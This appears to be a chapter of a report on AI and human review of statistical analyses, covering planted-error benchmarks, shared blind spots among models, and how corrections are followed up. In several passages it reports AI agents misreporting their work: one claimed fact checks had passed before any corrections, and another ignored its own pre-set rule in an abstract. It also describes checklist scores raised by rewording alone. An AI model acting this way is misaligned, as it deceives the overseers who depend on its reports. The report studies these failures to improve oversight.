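In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They altered numbers, broke equations, misreported what cited papers had found and made sections contradict each other. They then ran twelve AI reviewers, some with a one-sentence request for a referee report and some with almost 6,000 words of instructions. The table gives the share of planted errors found.

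| | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Skepthical | – | 71% | – | 77% |

Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and has to open the cited papers. Two small models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors. One had been trained on about 79,000 past conference reviews, so it could presumably write text that looked like a review without finding many errors.

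Claude Code could run programs whether it was given the short request or the long instructions. On the astrophysics papers, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts when given the short request. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found about twice as many errors. It could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. It found 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical found 47%. Citation errors are common in medicine too. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu cite an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*).

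To count false flags, Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, a panel of AI models judged fewer than 10% of the flags to be clearly false, though the figure for flags about mathematics was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. In SPOT, by contrast, 94% of the best model's flags counted as false. Most of this gap probably comes from how the flags were counted. SPOT treated every flag not on its list as false, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues set aside tentative comments and called a flag false only if it was clearly wrong. Someone who has to read all the comments will find a higher share of false flags than Zubeldia and colleagues reported, but a lower share than SPOT did.

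Searching harder for errors can also produce more false flags. A 471-word prompt that simply named the four kinds of error raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics from 61% to 69%, but also raised its share of false flags from 9% to 17%.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, which are closer to medical research in their methods. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst, a commercial tool, found 30. Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about the omission, because without that statement the researchers could have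 measured 20 outcomes and reported only one.

These scores are well above the three errors in nine that the BMJ's reviewers found, but the comparison isn't fair to the reviewers because they read different papers with different errors, and neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues gave their papers to human reviewers. AI systems also helped create the planted errors, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that such errors may be easy for AI reviewers to notice.

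### When the answer key is wrong

That paper also audited a sample of its planted errors by hand and found that only 82.5% were valid. A checker that correctly ignored the invalid ones would have lost marks.

The same thing can happen to a checker that disagrees with an expert. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations, with solutions they had worked out themselves. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers from the AI agent GPT-6 Astra did not match the experts' and at first counted as errors. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and their corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. Astra ended with 49 of 50 right, at less than $3 a problem.

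*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 98 errors it counted on one physics benchmark, 86 were faults in the benchmark, four were grading mistakes and eight were the model's.

Suppose a test document contains 15 known errors, and a checker raises 20 flags, 12 of which match. Its precision is 60% and its sensitivity is 80%. If five of the eight "false" flags turn out to be real errors that nobody had listed, its precision is actually 85% (17 of 20 flags), and so is its sensitivity (17 of 20 errors). Son and colleagues considered such discoveries highly unlikely in SPOT, which tested much weaker models. With current models, somebody should check the supposed false alarms before discarding them.

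That person should also re-examine some of the cases where checker and key agree, because if both contain the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look. A shared mistake was unlikely in *TheoPhysEval* because the answers were numbers that are hard to arrive at by accident. It is more likely when the answer is yes or no, such as whether an analysis should have adjusted for age.

### Reporting checklists

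Checking a manuscript against a reporting guideline suits AI systems better than open-ended review, because the list tells them what to look for. Researchers presented several tests of such checking at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, a meeting on the study of journal review. In *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models for Extraction of CONSORT*, Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo gave three chatbots 50 trial reports as submitted to The BMJ. Each chatbot had to fill in the 37-item CONSORT checklist, and a person with expertise in trials did the same.

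| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items answered | 88% | 80% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 56% | 61% |
| Specificity | 93% | 99% | 66% |
| Precision (calculated from the above) | about 70% | about 94% | about 23% |

The abstract does not define a positive result, but the figures imply that about 15% of the items were positive, so these were presumably the missing ones. Gemini and Claude had almost the same overall accuracy, 93%, but accuracy alone would not show a journal that they would be useful for different jobs. Gemini found nearly all the missing items, with some false alarms. Claude's flags were nearly always right, but it overlooked almost half of the missing items and left a fifth of all items unanswered.

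The chatbots averaged about a minute or less per manuscript. The researchers ran this test in February 2025, so the exact scores matter less than Gemini's ability to find missing items when it had a list. Litvak's systems had no such list, and the errors they all missed were deletions. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same papers, but the beginners using COBPeer also did well, apparently because they had a list too.

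High scores on checklists can also be less impressive than they seem. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 119 questions about trial protocols and reports. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.856 out of a maximum of 1. Giving the most common answer to each question, without reading the article, scored 0.764.

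### AI reviews at conferences and journals

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers produced a clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of errors, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated and chose whether to answer. Among the reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would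 have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers. Their system, which examines a paper in several stages, found 64% of them, while a model given a single request found 43%. For errors about a paper's significance, the stage devoted to them found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%. The system left out some correct findings when it wrote the final review, which is a reason to keep the intermediate reports.

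Google's PAT instead sent its reviews only to the papers' authors. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions before the deadlines of STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML 2026, a conference on machine learning. Of the authors who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said PAT had found a theoretical problem that took over an hour to fix. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist, said it had found a fatal bug in his algorithm, which he repaired in time. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most frequent complaints was that PAT had marked a correct proof as wrong.

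Medical journals have published less on AI review. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, compared 25 AI reviews with 10 human ones for five submissions to The BMJ. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, an experienced editor gave the AI reviews 4.1 out of 5 and the human reviews 2.7. These results are preliminary and come from one rater, and a constructive, well-organised review can still miss the error that matters. In economics, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced that they will add assessments from Refine.ink to their journals' submission process. Refine.ink is a commercial tool that found 57 of Litvak's 100 errors.

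Some conferences use AI to check the reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR, in which an AI agent commented on more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which were meant to make uninformative reviews more useful. That doesn't necessarily mean reviewers would find more errors. In 2026 ACL Rolling Review, a review service for computational linguistics, began a similar pilot. Its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* cautions that the tool may flag a sound review or pass a poor one.

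### Shared blind spots

Since AI reviews are cheap, an obvious way to catch more errors is to use several. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers miss different things. Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Two checkers that each miss 40% of errors will together still miss 40% if they miss exactly the same ones, and 16% if their misses are independent. Between these cases, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.24r, where r is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent, 1 for identical) and 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6.

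Zubeldia and colleagues measured this correlation for pairs of AI reviewers on the astrophysics papers and got values from about 0.2 to 0.54. At those values, two checkers that each miss 40% would together miss between 21% and 29%. The second checker is worth having, but it helps less than simply multiplying the two miss rates would suggest (16%).

In Litvak's results, pooling all the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. If the eleven systems in his table had missed errors independently, and all errors had been equally hard to find, fewer than one error in 6,000 would have escaped all of them. Instead, seven in 100 did. A twelfth system of the same kind would probably have missed those seven too, but a person with a list of required disclosures might have found them in minutes.

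Errors may coincide even more in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. This correlation measures how far forecasts were off in the same direction, so it can't be used directly in the formula above, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among three models as three independent confirmations.

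Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are accurate or share a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. A panel of the three highest-scoring models could therefore miss the same errors. Human reviewers also miss some of the same errors, as the BMJ experiment showed, but they have not all learned from much the same text.

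### Models reviewing their own work

Journals do not let authors review their own papers, partly because of self-interest and partly because an author who misunderstood a method will still misunderstand it when checking. Self-interest may be less of a concern with a new session of the same AI model, which has no memory of writing the analysis and no career to protect. But the new session has the same training, so the concern about repeating a misunderstanding applies in full.

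The evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide which planted errors each review had found, and tested whether each model favoured reviews from its own company's models. None did by any meaningful amount. But the models had a description of each planted error and only had to decide whether the review mentioned it, which left little room for preference. In Epoch AI's more open-ended tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Neither set of tests measured whether a model finds fewer errors in an analysis it wrote itself, which is what somebody checking an AI-generated analysis most needs to know.

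Until someone measures how much different models' errors overlap, a sensible default is to follow the journals' rule and use a checker from a different developer than the model that did the analysis. This reduces the overlap but does not remove it, so the second model should not be the only safeguard. Rerunning the code is a more independent check, because a language model's misconceptions do not affect whether a saved program reproduces a number.

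### A person and an AI system together

Combining a person with an AI system should in principle work better than combining two AI systems, because their mistakes are less alike. No experiment appears to have tested this by giving the same flawed papers to people alone, to an AI system alone and to the two together. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that comes closer. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to be reviewed with no AI help, with free use of an AI assistant, or with more structured guidance on using one. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The experiment includes no reviews written by AI alone and relies on ratings instead of known errors. It can therefore show whether committee members rate reviews higher when reviewers have AI help, but not how many errors a person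 and an AI system catch together.

The benefit of an AI checker depends on what people do with its flags. Suppose a person alone misses 70% of errors, an AI system misses 30%, and their misses are independent. Together they could miss as few as 21%. If the person wrongly dismisses a quarter of the system's correct flags, the system effectively catches 52.5% of errors instead of 70%, and the pair misses about 33%, slightly more than the AI system alone.

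People can also accept flags that are wrong. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, in *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered authors at NeurIPS 2024 a tool that checked their answers to a 15-question checklist. For more than half of the submissions, it recommended changing at least 12 of the 15 answers. Authors submitted a second time in 40 cases, and in 39 they had changed their answers. Yet in written comments, authors complained most often that the tool was inaccurate, and next most often that it was too strict. Some of the changes were real improvements, and authors who came back were probably the most willing to follow advice. Still, almost all of them changed answers after using a tool that many users found inaccurate, which suggests that some changed answers that had been right.

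Authors know their own papers, so they are well placed to reject a mistaken flag, but a person checking an AI-generated analysis may never have seen the data. That person should therefore ask for evidence with each flag, such as the line of code at fault or a recalculated number, and reject flags without any.

Human reviewers should also record their own findings before they read the AI system's. This keeps them from simply going to the passages it flagged, and comparing the two lists shows how much they overlap. No trial has tested this order for statistical review, but it requires only a little patience.

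Goldberg and colleagues also found that they could raise the tool's rating on 14 of the 15 questions by rewriting the checklist answers, without improving the paper. An AI agent that revises its report until an AI checker approves it could do the same, even if nobody intended it. The person should compare the final version with the first to see whether the analysis changed or only its description.

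### Price and coverage

The strongest argument for AI checkers is that they can give every analysis some scrutiny, including the routine ones that nobody would have sent to a specialist. Skepthical costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper. For about $12,000, it could review 4,946 documents, one for each run that Bertran and colleagues collected, and it could review many at the same time. A journal's statisticians would need decades to review that many. An AI system can also apply the same 37 questions to the fiftieth manuscript as to the first, which few volunteers would do with equal care.

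The low price doesn't include the time people need to check the model's comments. GPT-5.5 found 71 of Litvak's errors for 30 cents per paper, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. At ten minutes per comment, a person would need about eight and a half hours per paper to read and investigate them. Many of the comments may have been correct, since the original papers had faults too, but nobody checked. Running the model more times to catch more errors adds to this work. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, someone would have to read about 100 issues to find it.

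When an AI checker reviews every analysis, people may also wrongly assume that it has examined each one thoroughly. The AI reviewer in Miao and colleagues' experiment passed most of the slanted reports, but it had seen only a summary of each final analysis. The benchmarks in this section likewise use finished papers. An organisation checking an AI-generated analysis can also give the checker the data, code and log, and should ask it specific questions about them, such as how many models the agent fitted before choosing one. If the organisation tests its checker with planted errors, it should include deletions, the only kind of error that every system missed in Litvak's test.

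## Making sure that errors found are corrected

After a reviewer finds an error, someone has to pass the comment on, the authors have to act on it, and someone has to confirm that the change is right. In Gardner and Bond's study at the BMJ, four of the seven papers that were still unacceptable when published had faults that the statistician had already criticised.

### Flagged errors that reached print

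*The effect of dedicated methodology and statistical review on published manuscript quality* (Schriger, Cooper and colleagues, 2002) measured this at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal's methodology reviewers drew up a form with 84 items, 76 of them describing substandard work. Two raters applied it to the 32 original research articles in four consecutive issues, then looked up what the methodology reviewers had written about each item.

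Of the 1,519 ratings given to features of the published articles, 186 (12%) were "substandard". (The abstract gives 166, but only 186 fits its percentages and totals.) The methodology reviewers had commented on 82 of these 186 faults, which were published anyway. The reviewers had not mentioned the other 104, although they themselves had classed such features as substandard.

They had also commented on 132 features that were sound in the published version. Suppose that each of those comments led authors to fix a real fault, and that authors fixed nothing else. The manuscripts would then have started with 318 faults (186 + 132), of which the reviewers found 214 and the authors corrected 132:

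- Share of faults found: 214 / 318 ≈ 67%
- Share of those corrected: 132 / 214 ≈ 62%
- Share of all faults corrected: 132 / 318 ≈ 42%

The last figure would have risen to 62% if the reviewers had found everything, and to 67% if the authors had corrected everything the reviewers found, so better follow-up would have helped about as much as better detection. The true correction rate was probably below 62%, because some comments must have concerned features that were never faulty. Schriger and colleagues concluded that only half of the comments led to improvements.

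Hardwicke and Goodman list reasons why errors found in review still appeared in print. Some authors said they had fixed a problem when they had not. Some never received the comments. Others ignored or disputed them, and the editor in charge did not follow up. None of the published errors was fatal, so an editor may have reasonably left some of them uncorrected. The journal later changed its procedures.

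At the *Croatian Medical Journal*, authors' failure to follow the statistical editor's advice was only part of the problem. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Lukic and colleagues described 30 published papers that the editor had reviewed. Two had been satisfactory from the start, and the editor's comments improved three more. Another nine would have improved if their authors had followed all the advice. The other 16 would apparently have stayed unsatisfactory even then.

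### Changes for the worse

Authors can also damage a paper by doing what a reviewer asks. In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) studied 93 trial reports in BioMed Central journals, which publish every version of a paper with the reviews and the authors' replies. Between the first and last versions, authors typically added 20% to the text and deleted 11%.

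Hopewell and colleagues list 99 changes that improved the reporting and 24 that made it worse. In 27 cases, for example, authors toned down their conclusions to fit the results. But in three cases they inflated their conclusions, and in two they deleted the sample size calculation.

In the most common harmful change (15 cases), authors added an analysis that the reviewer had requested but did not label it as unplanned. Readers who don't know the analysis was unplanned will take a significant result too seriously.

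A further 16 comments had no effect on the paper because the authors either ignored them or answered only in their letter to the reviewers. Eleven of these comments concerned a small sample or a missing sample size calculation. When an author admits only in the letter that nobody calculated the sample size, the reviewer is satisfied, but readers of the paper don't learn that the calculation is missing.

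Authors are sometimes right to refuse a reviewer's request. One reviewer asked for a different primary outcome, and the authors replied that this was not the purpose of their study. If they had agreed, they would have replaced the trial's main question after seeing the results.

This study had no comparison group, and the researchers themselves judged which changes were harmful. They also could not see most of the editors' comments, so some changes may have had another cause.

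### A procedure for revisions

These failures suggest a four-step procedure. Most of it comes from Altman's advice to statistical reviewers, and no trial appears to have tested the whole procedure.

1. **The checker numbers the comments.** Altman preferred many separate comments to long paragraphs, each with a page number and, where possible, a better method. He also advised reviewers to mark the most important criticisms and to distinguish definite errors from preferences, because editors and authors often can't tell which is which.
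2. **The author answers every number.** The answer should give the place where the paper changed, or the reason it did not. If the author skips a comment, the gap in the numbering reveals it. Some faults are beyond repair by this stage, as was probably true of some that Cobo raised, and the paper should then state them as limitations.
3. **The checker reads the revised version.** The author's answers are not enough, since authors at the *Annals* reported corrections they had not made.
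4. **Someone decides disputes.** An editor without statistical training may not know whether a reviewer's request is reasonable, as Hardwicke and Goodman point out, and the authors may have a statistician of their own. Reviewers can also contradict each other, as Day and colleagues found.

The third step also matters because, as Altman warned, the details that authors supply can expose new and even fatal faults. Suppose a manuscript compares 200 legs without giving the number of patients. When the reviewer asks, the authors add that there were 100. This fully answers the comment, but it also reveals that the analysis wrongly counted legs instead of patients. Somebody who only checks that each comment was answered would approve the paper despite this error.

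The checker should compare the whole paper with the earlier version, not just the passages that drew comments. In another abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Purcell and colleagues traced 1,358 changes in 22 manuscripts at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, about 62 per manuscript. They could not trace 47% of the changes to anyone's request. Many of these added missing data, the kind of material Altman wanted reviewers to see.

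### How well AI systems revise

AI systems can correct many of the faults that a reviewer describes. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 30 machine-learning papers and their code. A leading conference had rejected 25 of the papers. The agent revised each paper five times, running new experiments where necessary, and an AI reviewer commented on each version. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), such as missing comparisons or unsupported claims, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty.

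The AI system in the maths experiment described earlier fixed a far smaller share of its flagged mistakes. The tasks are too different to say why, but "add this missing comparison" is much more specific about what to do than "this proof is wrong".

The papers improved much less when the agent received the same general request to review its own work in every round, instead of the reviewer's comments. However, part of the measured improvement may reflect one reviewer's taste. The average score rose by 1.16 points according to the AI reviewer that had guided the revisions, but by 0.65 according to a separate AI reviewer whose comments the agent never saw, though the two may also use the scale differently. Both figures compare the original with each paper's best-scoring revision, and choosing the best of five scores favours versions that scored well by chance.

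Neither the scores nor the 85% shows how many new faults the agent introduced. Suppose it receives 20 requests, carries out 17, and creates a new fault in 10% of those. A checker who goes down the list of requests will notice the three that remain but will probably miss the one or two new faults. *Science or Slop? (2026)* describes a system that deals with this by reviewing each paragraph an AI model has changed and restoring the old one if the research records don't support the new content.

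AI systems can also change more than anyone requested. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment (2026)*, climate scientists used an AI assistant to revise a scientific assessment, and it sometimes edited more than necessary. When they pressed it to consider a study with conflicting results, it could give that study more space than the rest of the evidence justified. The system dates from early 2026, and the case study doesn't report how often this happened. Still, a checker should watch for the same response to a mistaken criticism, because an agent might replace a correct analysis with a worse one where a human author might argue.

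More recent agents reject some of the criticism they receive. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent carried out five studies from start to finish. Before each study, a second AI model criticised the agent's proposed questions, and the agent adopted 89 of the 119 points at least in part. It often rejected references that it could not check in full.

After the first draft, a model from a different company reran the study and wrote a review. This time the agent adopted 29 of the 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. The most serious finding concerned a study of whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. When the agent shuffled the satellite data as a control, the results changed about as much as they did with the real data. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing the results, but ignored it in the abstract. After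 the review, it wrote instead that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data.

That correction changed a conclusion. But nobody reviewed the final versions against the 40 findings, so "adopted" describes the agent's response, not a verified repair. An editor at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who relied on the authors' letters would also have lacked verification that the errors were corrected.

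AI systems sometimes report checks that have not happened. *KAPPA (2026)* describes a team of AI agents that examines proofs in statistics papers. The agent that wrote the final reports made errors in every run. It claimed that a report had passed the fact check before anyone had made the corrections, and in one case it advised a paper's authors to add an argument that none of the reviewing agents had suggested. A separate fact-checking agent caught these errors by comparing each report with the records. It is unknown how often current agents claim to have fixed an error in a data analysis when they have not.

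### What becomes cheaper

The numbered comments and answers carry over to AI-generated analysis almost unchanged, and the third step becomes much easier. In the BioMed Central journals, a typical paper took 148 days from first to final submission, and much of that was presumably waiting. Fujimura's agent answered each review in 42 to 75 minutes. Its reviewer could rerun a study by starting one program that regenerated all the numbers, tables and figures, and the whole review took 20 to 73 minutes.

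An AI agent can redo an analysis quickly, so a checker can ask for a complete rerun from the original data after every correction. A small change early in an analysis can affect everything after it. If the agent updates only the table that the checker criticised, the report will mix old and new results.

A program can then list every number that differs from the previous version. In the immigration survey, for example, recoding the missing incomes should change any estimate that uses income, but not the average age of the full sample. If the average age changes too, the agent has altered something else. Few human authors would have the patience to respond to twenty comments with a separate correction for each, but an agent can do this, which lets the checker see which correction changed the conclusion.

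When a correction affects only one part of the work, checking it can be quick and cheap. After authors corrected a false lemma (an intermediate result in a proof), *KAPPA* rechecked it in 17 minutes for $5.06, because the system could isolate the lemma from the rest of the proof. In a data analysis, a later step may depend on an earlier exclusion in ways nobody wrote down, so rerunning everything is safer.

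When analyses are easy to revise, there are also more sets of results to choose from. The checker should therefore see every version, and the report should label any analyses added after seeing the results, including those the checker requested.

When an AI agent and a human reviewer disagree, neither should win automatically. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers (2026)* cites a comparison in which an AI agent and a human auditor examined the same 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86%. A third check of the nearly 50 remaining claims found errors by both the agent and the auditor. Running a calculation can settle a disagreement about it, but deciding whether to adjust for differences between countries takes judgement from someone who knows the subject and the methods.

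Correcting one report doesn't prevent the same error in the next, so someone has to add the lesson to the agent's instructions and test whether it worked. Fujimura did this over 13 development runs. Reviewers' main criticism was most often that a study's result followed from its definitions or from how its data arose, so Fujimura added a check for this to the instructions. The agent applied the check in all five later studies, but in 19 of 20 reviews of the finished papers, AI reviewers still judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

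## Deciding how much to check: cost, staffing and sampling

Every check takes somebody's time, and an AI agent can produce analyses faster than anyone can read them. An organisation using such agents therefore has to decide how many analyses to check, which ones, and how closely.

### Hours, fees and delay

In their 2011 trial, Cobo and colleagues timed the senior statistician who compared manuscripts with reporting guidelines. On average, he took 28 minutes to read a paper and 41 minutes to write his requests. At that rate, 1,000 papers would take about 1,150 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work for one person. Bruce and colleagues report that the BMJ's ordinary reviewers, when they had no training, spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a review. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 papers once each would take about 1,800 hours.

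Both figures are for reading a manuscript, and checking the data takes much longer. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on a single spreadsheet, and the teams in Brodeur's project spent an average of 13 active days reproducing and testing each article. One person could therefore need less than a year or several decades to check 1,000 analyses, depending on what the checks involve.

Most peer reviewers work unpaid, but statisticians are in demand in many fields and gain little standing among other statisticians by reviewing medical papers. In Hardwicke and Goodman's survey, 55% of the 71 journals that regularly used statistical review paid for it. Statistical review can also delay a decision. About a quarter of these journals reported no delay, a quarter less than a week, a quarter one to two weeks, and a quarter longer.

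Statistical review also makes work for authors. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* surveyed authors it published from 2012 to 2016 about its statistical review, and 337 of 489 replied. In *Authors' Assessment of the Impact and Value of Statistical Review*, by Stack, Ludwig and colleagues, 58% reported considerable effort in answering the statistical editors. The improvement was worth the effort to 54% and not worth it to 10%. The survey left out authors whose papers the journal had rejected, who might have been less satisfied.

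An AI agent can answer twenty comments in an hour, which nearly eliminates the authors' share of the work but not the checker's.

### Why statistical review did not spread

Two surveys almost twenty years apart suggest that statistical review did not become more common at journals. *Statistical reviewing policies of medical journals* (Goodman, Altman and George, 1998) found that about a third of 114 journals guaranteed a statistical review for every manuscript they accepted, and about half left the decision to the editor. When Hardwicke and Goodman repeated the survey in 2017, 23% of 107 journals used statistical review for every article and 34% rarely or never did.

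The samples are too small to establish the apparent decline. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 22 percentage points to a rise of about 2, and the question was not exactly the same in both surveys. Only 29% of the journals approached for the later survey gave usable answers. Hardwicke and Goodman suspect that journals with statistical review were more likely to reply, and they had chosen leading journals. In a separate survey of 30 dermatology editors, 24 rarely used statistical review.

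In 1998 Goodman and colleagues suggested cost and the difficulty of finding reviewers as explanations. The wealthier journals did use more statisticians. Of the journals with the largest circulations, 82% had a statistical consultant on staff, compared with 31% of those with the smallest.

But the editors surveyed in 2017 expressed little concern about cost, time or recruitment. Of the 36 journals that rarely used statistical review, editors at 14 said their articles did not need it, and editors at eight said their ordinary reviewers and editors already handled the statistics. Editors at only nine mentioned a lack of money or reviewers. Some of the 14 may have been right, since the sample included journals that mainly publish review articles. The eight were probably too confident, because ordinary reviewers miss many errors.

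Recruitment looked harder in a more recent survey of 141 medical journal editors by Michal Ordak, a pharmacist at the Medical University of Warsaw. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Data verification* reports that 89.6% of the editors whose journals carried out statistical review had trouble finding people with enough experience. Both findings can be true. More than half of the journals that regularly used statistical review in 2017 chose reviewers from their own editorial teams, so they did not have to find someone new for each paper. Editors can also have trouble recruiting without seeing it as a reason to stop statistical review.

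The journals' belief that they did not need statistical review may be the more important warning for an organisation that uses AI agents. A manager who thinks the usual sign-off already covers the statistics will not budget for a specialist, however little one costs.

### Sharing reviewers

Hardwicke and Goodman propose a central pool of vetted methods reviewers. An author would obtain one statistical review before publication and could send it to any journal that considered the paper. Research grants already cover publication fees of several thousand dollars, so they could also cover a much smaller fee for the review. Journals or publishers could instead subscribe to the service. The pool would tell employers what their statisticians had contributed, which would give the statisticians a professional reason to take part.

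*Key statistical recommendations for medical journals* (Ordak, 2026) suggests that doctoral students in biostatistics review manuscripts for course credit, supervised by their instructor. Of the 150 researchers surveyed, 47% supported recruiting more reviewers in ways like this, and 67% wanted journals to get a statistical review whenever editors had doubts about an analysis.

Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement. A shared pool would suit hospitals or small research groups that use AI agents but can't employ a statistician. It would work best if reviewers received the data, code and log in a standard form, because otherwise they would spend the first hour of each review finding files. Students could do the narrower jobs, since undergraduates already rerun code for the American Economic Association and novices did well with COBPeer's compulsory questions. It is harder to judge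 whether an analysis suits its question, so the instructor would have to check the students' verdicts on that.

### Counting the errors that escape

A simple model helps to compare ways of spending the same effort. Suppose an organisation produces N analyses, and a share p of them contain one serious error each. Checkers examine a share c (the coverage), find a share s of the errors in what they examine (the sensitivity), and somebody corrects a share f of the errors they find. The number of errors that remain is

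escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × s × f)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 analyses (30%) contain a serious error. If checkers examine all 1,000 and find 60% of the errors, they find 180. If authors or agents then correct 70% of those, they fix 126 errors and 174 remain. If checkers examine only half of the analyses, 237 remain.

These inputs are invented. Based on Altman's checklists, an error rate of 30% is plausible for BMJ submissions in the early 1990s, but nobody knows the rate for current AI agents doing medical statistics. The product of s and f is 42%, which happens to match the rough estimate for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in the previous section.

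Changing one input at a time shows where extra effort would help:

| Change from the starting values | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| None | 174 |
| Checkers cover half of the analyses instead of all | 237 |
| Checkers find 80% of errors instead of 60% | 132 |
| Checkers find every error | 90 |
| Authors or agents correct 90% of the errors found instead of 70% | 138 |
| Half as many analyses contain an error | 87 |

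If nobody follows up 30% of a checker's findings, 90 errors remain even when the checker finds every error. Halving the errors made in the first place does slightly better than perfect detection. This may be achievable with an AI agent, because one corrected instruction, such as to count patients rather than legs, can prevent the same error in hundreds of later analyses.

When the number of hours is fixed, checking more analyses leaves less time to find errors in each. About 575 hours would allow a checker to spend 69 minutes on each of 500 analyses or 35 minutes on each of 1,000. If a checker finds 60% of errors in the longer time, the shorter check finds more errors in total only if it still catches more than 30%. It probably would for errors that can be found with a checklist or a program, such as an estimate outside its confidence interval. But half an hour may be too short to discover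 that the comparison group was unsuitable.

The formula leaves out the new errors that corrections introduce and the work of investigating false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of the 700 sound analyses, somebody has to investigate 70 analyses that need no correction.

### Cheap checks and expensive flags

At the prices in the 2026 tests described earlier, an AI system could review 1,000 finished papers for $300 to $2,410. Having it also examine the data and the log would cost more.

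Suppose an AI system checks all 1,000 analyses in the example but finds only half of the errors. If the organisation still corrects 70% of the errors found, 195 remain, fewer than the 237 that remain when a better checker covers half of the analyses.

Following up the flags costs far more than the model's reviews. At five flags per analysis and ten minutes per flag, 1,000 analyses would take a person 833 hours, nearly three-quarters of the time the statistician in the Spanish trial would have needed to review everything himself. An organisation that budgets only for the model will end up with a long list of unread flags, and f in the formula will fall towards zero.

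Because AI systems share blind spots, people should also examine some of the analyses that the system passed.

### Choosing what a person checks

Journals that can't send every paper to a statistician often let someone else choose which ones to send. *BMC Medicine* relies on its subject reviewers to say when a paper needs a statistical review. *How to spot a statistical problem* (Greenwood and Freeman, 2015) gives these reviewers a list of warning signs, including missing detail in the methods or results and interpretations that the evidence does not support. It also encourages reviewers who can't confirm that the statistics are appropriate to recommend review by a specialist.

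That last rule is a sensible safeguard because it applies even when the reviewer hasn't found a fault. But it depends on reviewers recognizing what they don't know. A surgeon who doesn't know that the outcomes of operations by the same surgeon tend to be correlated may feel able to confirm an analysis that treats them as independent.

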